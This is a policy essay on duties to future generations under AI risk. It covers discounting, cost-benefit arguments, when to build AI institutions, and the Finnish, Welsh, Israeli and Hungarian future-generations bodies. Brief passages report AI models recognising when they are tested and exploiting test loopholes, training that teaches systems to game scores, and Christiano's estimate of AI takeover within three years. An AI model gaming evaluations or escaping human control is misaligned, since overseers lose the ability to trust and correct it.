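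Where exactly the threshold lies matters less for the gravest AI harms, because people under permanent surveillance who cannot change their government would fall below any standard that includes basic rights. Being less prosperous than it might have been would not by itself put a population below such a standard.

The remaining reply, from Düvel and Schmidt, appeals to the rights of whoever comes later and doesn't depend on harm. James Woodward gives an example of how someone can be wronged without being harmed. An airline agent refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal was wrong even though it saved the man's life.

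Parfit answered the appeal to rights by saying that a person who is glad to be alive would waive any right that would have prevented her existence. But people can be glad that they exist and still object to how others treated them. Critics also say that the appeal to rights condemns too much, since it seems to blame an enslaved couple for having a child who will be a slave. It seems better to blame the enslavers. In the same way, the people who built a locked-in regime would have wronged the children born under it, and the parents would not.

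Each of these replies has problems, but they all imply that a policy is wrong if it leaves later people without basic rights, and such policies are the cases that matter most here. The replies differ on smaller losses, where only the appeal to overall welfare supports a duty to make people who already have enough even better off.

### Extinction leaves no later victims

If AI killed everyone, there would be no future people living below a threshold and no future rights to violate. Possible people have no right to come into existence, and a couple who decides not to have children wrongs nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory based only on future people's rights may give no reason to prefer a flourishing future population to an empty world. The killing would still violate the rights of everyone alive at the time, but we would need to explain why the absence of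 later generations makes it worse.

Impartial concern for welfare can explain why extinction would be bad, since the world would lose all the good lives that might have followed, but anyone who accepts this explanation has to deal with the repugnant conclusion. Samuel Scheffler focuses instead on the people alive before extinction. Much of what they value, such as cancer research or writing history, presupposes that others will continue it, and he conjectures that the prospect of extinction would make these activities pointless. Catriona McKinnon argues that creating a mechanism that could cause extinction does damage even if extinction never happens, because it threatens the security people need to live lives of value. Stewardship is a further reason to prevent extinction, which would end every tradition that earlier generations handed down.

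Public opinion on how bad extinction would be depends on how the question is asked. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many people therefore seem open to the idea that a lost future matters, but answers that shift this much with the wording only weakly support any particular theory.

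People would still be born after permanent disempowerment or lock-in, and they could object to the conditions they found. An argument for protecting future generations that relied only on rights would therefore apply more directly to these harms than to extinction, which gets most of the attention.

### Future people can give nothing back

People alive at the same time can trade, make promises and retaliate, but people living in 2200 can neither help nor harm anyone alive today. Some philosophers, including David Gauthier, tie claims of justice to the ability to benefit or harm the other party, and on that view distant generations have no such claims.

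A theory of rights can also support a duty to protect future people. According to the will theory, a person has a right only if she can demand that others respect it or release them from it, which future people cannot do. The interest theory, associated with Joseph Raz, requires only that the right protect some interest of hers. The interest theory looks stronger, because the will theory has trouble explaining why a newborn baby has rights. More generally, few people think they may mistreat someone too weak to repay or punish them, and complete power over another person is usually a reason to take more care.

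Another response widens the idea of reciprocity. Living people received vaccines, courts and much knowledge from predecessors whom they can never repay directly, so they repay the debt by passing something on to later generations. But this argument seems to excuse any generation that inherited very little. Rawls faced a form of this problem, since people in his thought experiment cannot know whether earlier generations saved for them. In 1971 he assumed that they would care about their descendants. He later dropped this assumption and asked which principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed, whether or not those generations did.

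Future people cannot reciprocate, but this is more of an obstacle to fulfilling the duty to protect them than a reason to doubt it. Stephen Gardiner describes a "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes modest benefits for itself and passes on burdens that accumulate for all its successors. Later generations cannot sue or retaliate, so people alive now have little to fear from neglecting the duty. This is a reason to write the duty into institutions, although it leaves open who could legitimately speak for future people.

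### Discounting future lives

Even someone who accepts a duty to future people may think that it weakens with time. Economists who discount the future express this view as a yearly percentage, the discount rate. The usual formula takes its name from Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a model of optimal saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

- *r* is the discount rate for consumption, meaning the goods and services that money buys.
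- *δ* (delta) is the pure rate of time preference, which lowers the weight of people's wellbeing only because it comes later.
- *η* (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it equals 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.
- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

Suppose that consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and η is 1.5. Then ηg is 3 per cent, and a government should discount future money at that rate even if δ is zero. This is not unfair to future people, because they will be richer and an extra dollar will do less for them than for someone poorer today.

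The same reasoning doesn't apply to future people's lives, because a death is no less bad in a rich society. Let *V* be the wellbeing lost from one death, and *u* the wellbeing gained from an extra dollar in the year of the death. The death then costs *V/u* dollars. As people grow richer, *u* falls by about ηg a year, so the dollar cost of a death rises by about ηg a year. Discounting that cost at δ + ηg cancels the growth, so the effective discount rate is only δ. An analyst who keeps the dollar value of a life fixed for two centuries and discounts it at the full rate therefore mistakenly undervalues future lives.

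The mistake would be very large. To find what 1,000 deaths in 200 years would count as today, divide 1,000 by (1 + rate)²⁰⁰:

| Yearly rate applied to lives | 1,000 deaths in 200 years count as |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 819 deaths today |
| 2% | about 19 |
| 3% | about 2.7 |
| 7% | about 0.001 |

The US government uses the higher discount rates. Shulman and Thornley report that the Environmental Protection Agency uses 2 and 3 per cent, while the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to try 3 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, a disaster that killed 750,000 people two centuries from now would count about as much as one death this year.

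Thinkers as different as Sidgwick, Ramsey, Rawls and Parfit all rejected discounting people's wellbeing merely because it lies in the future, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A small positive δ can still be justified by the chance that nobody will be alive to suffer the harm. If humanity faces a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, it has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving 200 years, so 1,000 deaths at that point would count as roughly 819. Justifying a δ of 3 per cent this way would require believing that humanity has less than one chance in 300 of surviving that long. The argument also becomes circular if much of the risk comes from AI, because a government would be using the danger as a reason to spend less on reducing it.

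Defenders of higher discount rates often appeal to opportunity cost. A dollar invested at 3 per cent grows to about $369 in 200 years, so perhaps people alive now should invest and let later generations buy their own protection. That could work for harms that money can repair, if every government until then left the fund alone. But money could not bring back an extinct species or remove a regime that controlled all the weapons.

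A more serious worry is that a δ of zero, combined with an enormous future population, would oblige the living to give up nearly everything. The natural remedy is to limit how much any generation must sacrifice, as Rawls did. A discount rate is a poor way to set that limit, because it reduces the weight given to preventing a distant disaster by the same proportion whether prevention requires a small sacrifice or a ruinous one.

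### Are the interests of people now alive enough?

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government can act without settling this debate, because if AI could kill people who are alive today, self-interest justifies a large effort to prevent it. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are spread evenly over time, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

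They then consider a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they assume, cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting for ten years at 7 per cent. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package would be worth its cost for their sake alone.

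The calculation depends heavily on the 0.1-point figure, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar rather than derive from evidence. It also applies more to pandemics than to AI, because AI safety and governance account for no more than $10 billion of the spending.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone and reaches a similar result. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk makes sense even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. For comparison, he estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

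These arguments are politically useful because voters can accept them out of self-interest, without agreeing about population ethics. But counting only people who already exist can also support haste. Bostrom (2026) takes this approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would defeat ageing and raise this to about 1,400. In his simplest model, launching it at once increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. If the gain were only 20 extra years, the limit would drop to about 33 per cent.

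Bostrom finds that if safety research improves during a delay, the best delay is usually a matter of years, though it can be much longer when starting conditions are very dangerous. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautions that judging the best timing overall would mean considering other important factors. The 97 per cent figure also depends almost entirely on the hope of very long lives.

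Including future generations would change the result considerably. With a fifty-year delay, many people now living would die before the new medicine arrived, but people born in 2300 would lose very little. Extinction would deprive them of their whole lives, if never existing counts as a loss. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

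People who consider only their own interests also give little weight to whether a catastrophe is permanent. To them, a catastrophe that killed most of humanity would be roughly as bad as one that killed everybody, although people could rebuild only after the first. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this problem when discussing refuges, shelters where a small group could survive and later restore civilisation. Refuges would save few of the people now alive, so a government that counted only the safety of its present population would hardly ever build one.

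Their solution is to count what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future people. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they think would fund extensive refuges. They also argue that their approach would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each further measure reduces risk by less. They illustrate this argument with invented numbers, so it remains a plausible conjecture.

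Cost-benefit analysis is weakest at accounting for slow harms that living people would barely notice. Citizens might give up control over their institutions in exchange for decades of comfort and die content with the trade, leaving their great-grandchildren unable to reverse it. The analysis would count this as a loss only to the extent that today's citizens were willing to pay to prevent it. But if future people have rights of their own, the trade wrongs them regardless of what today's citizens would pay.

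## Is it better to build before the worst harms or to wait for evidence?

People who accept a duty to later generations can still disagree about when to act on it. A government that creates an AI institution this year has to guess which harms it will face. If it waits ten years, it will know more but may be able to do less.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and daily habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is the car. An early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time the larger effects were obvious, people had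 built suburbs and industries around driving.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open which mistake is worse.

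### Why an institution built late might do less

The dilemma favours acting early only if there are also reasons to think that an AI institution founded after a clear warning would achieve less than one founded now.

One reason to build early is that the number of organisations to supervise keeps growing. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that limits on what AI systems can do, or on who may use them, become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By the time Bernardi and colleagues wrote, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. A regulator has a more manageable job if it starts while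 there are only a few large companies to supervise. Once any small firm can build a dangerous system, the regulator has to watch every firm or miss some.

Some decisions also can't be undone. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and remove the model's safeguards more easily. Nobody can recall the model afterwards, so an institution created later could restrict the next model but not that one.

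New systems can also spread fast. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) notes that Google's founders took about five years to bring their search research to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, an advance in predicting which links people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. The companies that fund frontier AI research now own much of the software everyone else depends on, and they can deliver a new model as an update. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think research usually takes a long time to become widely used products. Lazar concedes that if this holds for AI, there is more time to wait for evidence.

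Stix adds a political reason, drawn from historical institutionalism, which studies how institutions shape later politics. A government comes to understand AI and act on it through the procedures and expertise of its AI bodies, so the first few bodies matter more than later ones. Stix says early choices matter much more because experts can't forecast AI's progress and disagree about its path. This doesn't show that building now is the right choice, since founders who can't foresee what a body will need to do may do better to wait.

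The case for early action relies heavily on some harms being irreversible. An institution built late can still compensate families whom a tax authority wrongly accused of fraud, but it can do nothing after extinction and very little against a regime that has already entrenched itself. For irreversible harms, waiting makes sense only if a clear warning is likely to come early enough for people to build an institution before the damage is complete.

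### Forecasts, wrong targets and lost benefits

People have often been wrong about what new technology would do to society. Lazar's examples include predictions that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions by itself, that recommendation software would trap everyone among people who agreed with them, and that targeted advertising would let companies control behaviour. Later research found that targeted advertising has modest effects, if any. The people who made these predictions reasoned directly from what a technology could do to what society would become, and ignored how people and institutions respond. An office founded on one of these predictions would have started with the wrong staff and powers.

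Forecasts of AI's abilities have also been wrong, and recently they have been too low. The evaluation group METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert would need to do it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the best model METR had measured could complete about half of the tasks that take a person five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

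Expert opinion about when AI will match people has moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that three researchers associated with AI Futures, a forecasting group, pushed back their expected dates for AGI during 2025. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, then brought their dates forward again in 2026. A parliament that designed an institution around either set of dates would soon have been relying on forecasts that experts had revised.

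Acting early also takes benefits away from people who would have used AI well. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing a model's knowledge of virology, which might hinder a terrorist but could also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. Future generations would lose some of these benefits too, because if a medical discovery comes ten years late, everyone who needed it in the meantime has to go without it.

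The case for waiting assumes that time will bring better evidence, which is doubtful with AI. According to the International AI Safety Report, tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could release a dangerous capability without noticing. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to speeding up AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who worked on the safety report, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an update to the first edition because a single annual report could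 not capture the pace of change.

A government that wants to wait for evidence needs someone to collect it. Companies hold much of the best evidence, and outsiders may not see it unless an official has the power to ask for it. When governments build institutions early, this evidence-gathering is probably the easiest part to defend, because the information would be useful whether the danger turned out to be large or small.

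### Preparing without predicting

Anticipatory ethics means identifying a technology's moral problems before it is widely used, so that people can change its design. Lazar thinks it is especially useful under four conditions: the technology is advancing rapidly, the gap between discovery and wide use could be short, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence those outcomes in advance. He considers the second condition contentious for AI and the other three clearly met. The fourth is unusual because an ethicist can advise on whether to permit a new drug but can't adjust its side effects, whereas developers can change how an AI system behaves while they are building it.

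Lazar's evidence that this can work comes from machine learning systems that help make decisions about people. Researchers showed early on that careless use of these systems would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities, and they proposed ways to reduce the bias. He says the harm has been less severe than a reader of that research might have feared, and he credits the warnings. He may be right, but we would also see less harm than feared if the researchers had exaggerated the danger. Because successful prevention is hard to tell from a false alarm, an institution that prevents harm may later struggle to justify its budget.

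To avoid the errors of past forecasters, Lazar recommends staying within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI and society. Within it, researchers should suppose that AI gains a particular ability and ask which hazards would follow, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents might learn to do most of what a person can do on a computer. A few large technology companies already dominate the online economy, so these agents would probably concentrate power further. A competition authority could prepare for this without knowing when it would happen.

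Lazar thinks that even AI that transforms every sector of society may be foreseeable, because it will probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies. He admits that reasonable experts disagree. If he is right, people can write procedures now and adapt them at short notice. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer similarly promises particular safeguards if its models reach a particular ability. A parliament could likewise create a small body whose powers grow when AI passes a stated threshold. This works only if somebody can tell when AI has passed the threshold.

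### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows what the decision depends on. Suppose an institution costs 10 units and a severe harm costing 100 units will occur with probability *p*. Building the institution now would prevent 60 per cent of the loss. Building it after a warning would prevent only 20 per cent, but the government would pay for it only if the warning came.

- **Build now:** the government pays 10 for certain and loses 40 if the harm occurs, so the expected cost is 10 + 40*p*.
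- **Wait:** if the harm occurs, the government pays 10 and loses 80, so the expected cost is 90*p*.

Building now and waiting cost the same when the probability *p* is 0.2. When *p* is 0.05, building now costs 12 and waiting costs 4.5. When *p* is 0.5, building now costs 30 and waiting costs 45.

The option value of waiting is the money saved when no harm occurs, or 10 × (1 − *p*). The price of waiting is the extra loss of 40 when it does occur, or 40*p*. Each equals 8 when *p* is 0.2. More generally, if *C* is the cost of the institution, *H* the size of the harm, *e* the share of it that an early institution prevents and *l* the share that a late one prevents, building now is better when *p* is greater than

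C / (C + (e − l) × H)

The result depends on the difference between *e* and *l*, which measures how much delay weakens the institution:

| Share of the loss that a late institution prevents | Build now if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 60% (as good as an early one) | never |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 17% |

If a late institution worked as well as an early one, waiting would be better at every probability below 1, however terrible the harm. Anyone arguing for building early must therefore show that a late institution would work less well, not just that the danger is large. When delay does reduce effectiveness, the size of the harm matters a great deal. Raising it from 100 to 1,000, with the other figures unchanged, would make building now better at any probability above about 2.4 per cent.

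The figures for waiting hold only if a warning always comes. Suppose a late institution works as well as an early one, but only half of severe harms give any warning. The expected loss from waiting is then 75*p*, because a harm without warning causes the full loss of 100. Building now is better if the probability of severe harm is above 29 per cent.

Now suppose there is a one in four chance that the founders aim the institution at the wrong problem. It would then prevent nothing, cost another 20 by blocking useful AI, and take up the political space a better body would have needed. The expected cost of building now rises to 15 + 55*p*, and the probability at which it becomes worthwhile more than doubles, from 20 to 43 per cent.

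Much of this cost comes from leaving the mistake uncorrected. If officials found the fault early, after it had caused only 5 units of lost benefits, and spent another 5 to correct it, building now would cost 12.5 + 40*p* and be worthwhile if *p* were above 25 per cent. So a founding law that makes mistakes easier to find and correct, for example by requiring regular reviews, considerably weakens the case for waiting.

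The government could also start small. Suppose it spends 2 units on a body that gathers information and trains staff, and pays the remaining 8 only after a warning. If this preparation lets the full institution prevent 40 per cent of the loss, the expected cost is 2 + 68*p*. With a sound design, starting small would be the cheapest choice at probabilities between about 9 and 29 per cent. Below that range waiting would be cheapest, and above it building the whole institution at once would be.

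Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and different invented figures would change the answer. The example also treats the harm as a single event with a known probability, which overstates what anyone knows. But people who disagree about early institutions can use it to find out whether their disagreement is about the probability of harm, the damage done by delay or the risk of bad design.

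### Does AI move too fast for this?

A new treaty body or regulator can take years to set up, and some researchers now think that AI could escape human control sooner than that.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems with human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. He puts the chance of this within three years at about 50 per cent if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the true figure is lower, because he hopes governments will slow development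 sharply. He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his concern that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for really helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates for a different event, from a panel surveyed in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel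 would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, which implies an overall chance of roughly one in five by that date.

These estimates can't be compared directly. A system might escape human control while still performing badly in several professions, or before any company offered it for sale, and one that met the panel's whole definition might remain under control. So someone could accept a date near 2050 for the panel's version of AGI and still worry about takeover much sooner. Even so, Christiano and the median panellist probably disagree a lot about how quickly AI is becoming powerful.

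Both estimates are open to doubt. Christiano's is one person's judgement, although he knows the field well. The panel may be too cautious, since AI came close to one of its year-end forecasts within weeks. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This makes the panel's later dates less reassuring, although it could still be right about 2050, because progress on software tasks may be a poor guide to progress in medicine or law.

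In the worked example, a short timeline makes the harm more likely to come soon, which favours building now, but it also makes a new institution less likely to be ready. Suppose that half of the risk falls before any institution could be working. An early institution would then prevent 30 per cent of the loss and a late one 10 per cent, and the probability needed to justify building now would rise from 20 to 33 per cent. A short timeline therefore weakens the case for slow institutions, but it does not justify waiting, because a government that starts later will be even less ready.

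Speed affects what governments should build first. If Christiano is right, the powers that matter are those ministers could use within months, such as emergency orders and existing regulators' access to companies. Constantin reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop some of their work on algorithms immediately, which no new agency could bring about in time. If the panel's dates are right, there is time to negotiate a treaty or train a generation of inspectors. Since nobody knows which is right, a government has reason to do some of each, starting with whatever works soonest.

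### Reforming institutions and building resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so limit the effects on society. They criticise both technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They think slowing change can provide valuable time, but that preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks improvements, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

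Kapoor and colleagues illustrate their position with medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, partly because of regulation and the need for safety. They want to ask whether regulators could make testing faster and more efficient, whereas many people would just conclude from the delay that AI will change little. On this view, building institutions early means reforming existing ones as well as adding new ones to watch for catastrophe.

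Their claim about pace is harder to assess. They cite a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, as they should, since such results can go out of date within months. If they are right, governments have more time than Christiano thinks. But reforming a medical regulator or a court system takes a long time, so their view also gives governments a reason to start soon.

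Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Bernardi and colleagues define it as society's capacity to adapt, and describe three uses for it: to discourage or obstruct a harmful use of AI, to prevent the initial damage, and to limit the damage that follows. For example, if someone uses AI to mislead voters, a government can make election interference a crime, teach the public to recognise fakes and, in an extreme case, rerun the election. Societies do some of this without a plan, but deliberate effort helps. British pedestrian deaths fell partly because people became more careful, but also because of speed limits and road safety campaigns.

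Resilience is a good choice for a government that doubts its own forecasts. Backup systems for a power grid are useful whether an attack comes from an AI agent or a criminal gang, and even if no attack comes. They also don't restrict anyone's research, so a wrong guess about the threat does less harm. This answers much of the argument for waiting, at least for harms from which people can recover. But extinction would leave nobody to recover, and a locked-in regime would control the courts and elections that people normally use to put things right. To prevent those harms, an institution has to be able to stop a dangerous system before it causes them, and that kind of power also does the most damage if the institution's founders have misjudged the threat.

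## What happened to the public offices already created for future generations?

Israel, Hungary, Finland and Wales have each given a public body the job of looking after people not yet born. They set them up between 1993 and 2016, mostly without AI in mind, and gave them very different powers. Israel's closed after five years, and Hungary's lost most of its power after about four. The Finnish and Welsh bodies still operate, and in November 2026 the Welsh commissioner called for a pause on new AI data centres.

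*Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) compared all four with advisory bodies in Scotland and Singapore. It assessed whether each one influenced decisions and got politicians and the public talking about later generations, and how long it lasted. Natalie Jones later helped establish a group in the British parliament that supported a bill for future generations, so the assessment is a sympathetic one.

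### Israel and Hungary

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. A special parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, and the Speaker made the appointment. Anyone who had been active in politics during the previous two years was ineligible. A council of scientists, intellectuals, clergymen and other public figures advised the commissioner.

The commissioner could give an opinion on any bill or regulation that seemed to affect future generations, and could also initiate bills. The remit covered twelve policy areas, including science, technology, health and the economy. Jones and colleagues list a veto among the commission's powers. Since the commissioner had no vote in the Knesset, the veto probably worked through delay. If members have to wait for the commissioner's comment, the commissioner can hold up a bill, and just before a budget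 deadline or the end of a session that can be enough to stop it from passing.

The founders gave the commission a mandate of only five years. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, apparently to save money. Knesset members never had to defend a decision to abolish the commission, because it ended unless they acted to continue it. They may have wanted to save money, but a tight budget is also a convenient reason to drop an office that slows down legislation, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

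Hungary created its Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in 2008. Parliament elected the commissioner, who had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental protection or nature conservation. Nobody could take the job within four years of holding political office or belonging to a party.

The Hungarian commissioner's main task was to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The office investigated citizens' complaints. If it found that someone was damaging the environment, the commissioner could call for the activity to stop, backed by the police and other enforcement bodies, and could take the matter to court. The office pursued more than 200 substantive cases a year and won many of them. It also advised on environmental legislation and researched long-term development. Jones and colleagues count it among the strongest such bodies any country has created,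 but note that its subject was fairly narrow and that individual complaints used up much of its time and money.

Fidesz, the right-wing party that won the 2010 election, then wrote a new constitution, which took effect in January 2012 and merged Hungary's four parliamentary commissioners into a single office. The commissioner for future generations became a deputy there, with far fewer powers and a much smaller budget. Jones and colleagues think politicians probably wanted to weaken an office that had interfered with both business and government. They add that too few members of the public knew about its work to defend it, although it had started with support from civil society groups and from across the political spectrum.

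That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Three other commissioners lost their separate offices in the same reform, so Fidesz was not reacting only to what the environmental commissioner had done. A party that wanted fewer independent checks on government would have had a reason to merge all four offices.

### Finland's committee

The Finnish parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members are all members of parliament, and the parties share the seats in proportion to their number of MPs. Every four years the prime minister commissions a government report on Finland's future, and the committee writes parliament's response. Otherwise it mostly chooses its own subjects. It studies research, holds discussions with other parts of government about long-term problems in their work, and organises events for the public.

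Finland's parliamentary committee cannot block a bill, overrule a ministry or act on a citizen's complaint. But Jones and colleagues credit it with some power to set parliament's agenda, and report that governments have tended to adopt its responses. They suggest that it has lasted because it has enough power to have an effect but not enough to provoke a serious challenge. It also began with the support of every party and much of the public, in a country that already had an established community of futures researchers. Its members can raise its findings informally with colleagues and ministers, which would be harder for an outside commissioner.

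It is difficult to tell how much the committee has influenced policy. A government may adopt a response because the committee persuaded it, or because ministers already wanted nearly everything in it. Influence over an agenda is usually harder to document than a court victory.

The committee has a standing duty to examine how technological development affects society, so it can take up AI without a new law or mandate. This makes it well suited to gathering information early. For example, it could warn parliament that AI was weakening the tax base years before any minister proposed a bill. Persuading the government to act would still depend on the members' political skill, and the committee has no authority over companies.

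### How the Welsh system works

Wales, which has its own government and parliament (the Senedd) within the United Kingdom, went further than the other three by placing a duty on most of its public sector. *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Senedd, explains how the system works. The Senedd passed the law in 2015, and most of it took effect in April 2016.

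The Act covers 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards, fire authorities, the national museum and the tax authority. It has seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. Each body must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to all seven goals, publish its reasons for choosing them, take steps to meet them and report on progress each year.

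Public bodies also have to follow five "ways of working". They must balance short-term needs against the ability to meet long-term ones, and consider how to prevent problems from starting or getting worse. They must also check how each objective affects their other objectives and those of other bodies, look for ways to work together, and involve people with an interest in the result. These rules only cover how to reach a decision, so a council could follow all five and still choose the option most likely to get its members re-elected.

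Welsh ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner for seven years, after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker will serve until 2030. The length of the term gives the commissioner some protection from the electoral cycle. But the same ministers also set the commissioner's budget and run one of the bodies that the commissioner monitors.

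The commissioner can advise public bodies, do research and make recommendations. According to Minnis, a public body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow these recommendations. What counts as reasonable is open to argument, so Jones and colleagues go too far in describing the recommendations as binding. The commissioner's strongest power is to review, under section 20 of the Act, how far a public body is safeguarding the ability of future generations to meet their needs.

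Howe carried out two such reviews, one on public procurement in 2020 and one on the Welsh Government's own use of the Act in 2022. After the second, the government agreed to a programme of improvements, which the commissioner's office still checks. In July 2026, Walker launched his first review, Project Ynni, named after the Welsh word for energy. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) describes it as examining how ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy policy and infrastructure.

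The office has constantly struggled with funding. Walker told a hearing in February 2026 that he submits an estimate each year of what his office needs and receives less (Senedd *Equality and Social Justice Committee*, 2026). Its budget rises by a standard 2 per cent, and it still plans from one year's budget to the next. When eight more public bodies came under the Act in 2024, the office got no extra money to support them. Demand is also rising. The office gave 540 pieces of advice and support in one year and 825 in the first three quarters of the next. It has responded by putting training online and teaching other people to run its courses.

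The office also raised £2.9 million from outside sources over nine years, or about £320,000 a year, mostly by charging sponsors for places at a leadership academy for young people. Some of the sponsors are bodies that the commissioner monitors, including the environmental regulator and the Welsh Government. The sums are modest, and Walker says they pay for extra work rather than the core job. But if the office came to depend on this money, it would rely on the goodwill of organisations it may need to criticise.

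### Ten years of results

The Act and its commissioner can be credited with some successes. In April 2025 Walker published a report with 50 recommendations to the government and other public bodies. At the time, only 13 of the 56 bodies under the Act were accredited as paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum. Four more had joined them by February 2026. About half of the local boards that bring public services together had assessed climate risks in their area, and all have now done so or started. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new Welsh Government, reports that 50 public bodies replied to the recommendations.

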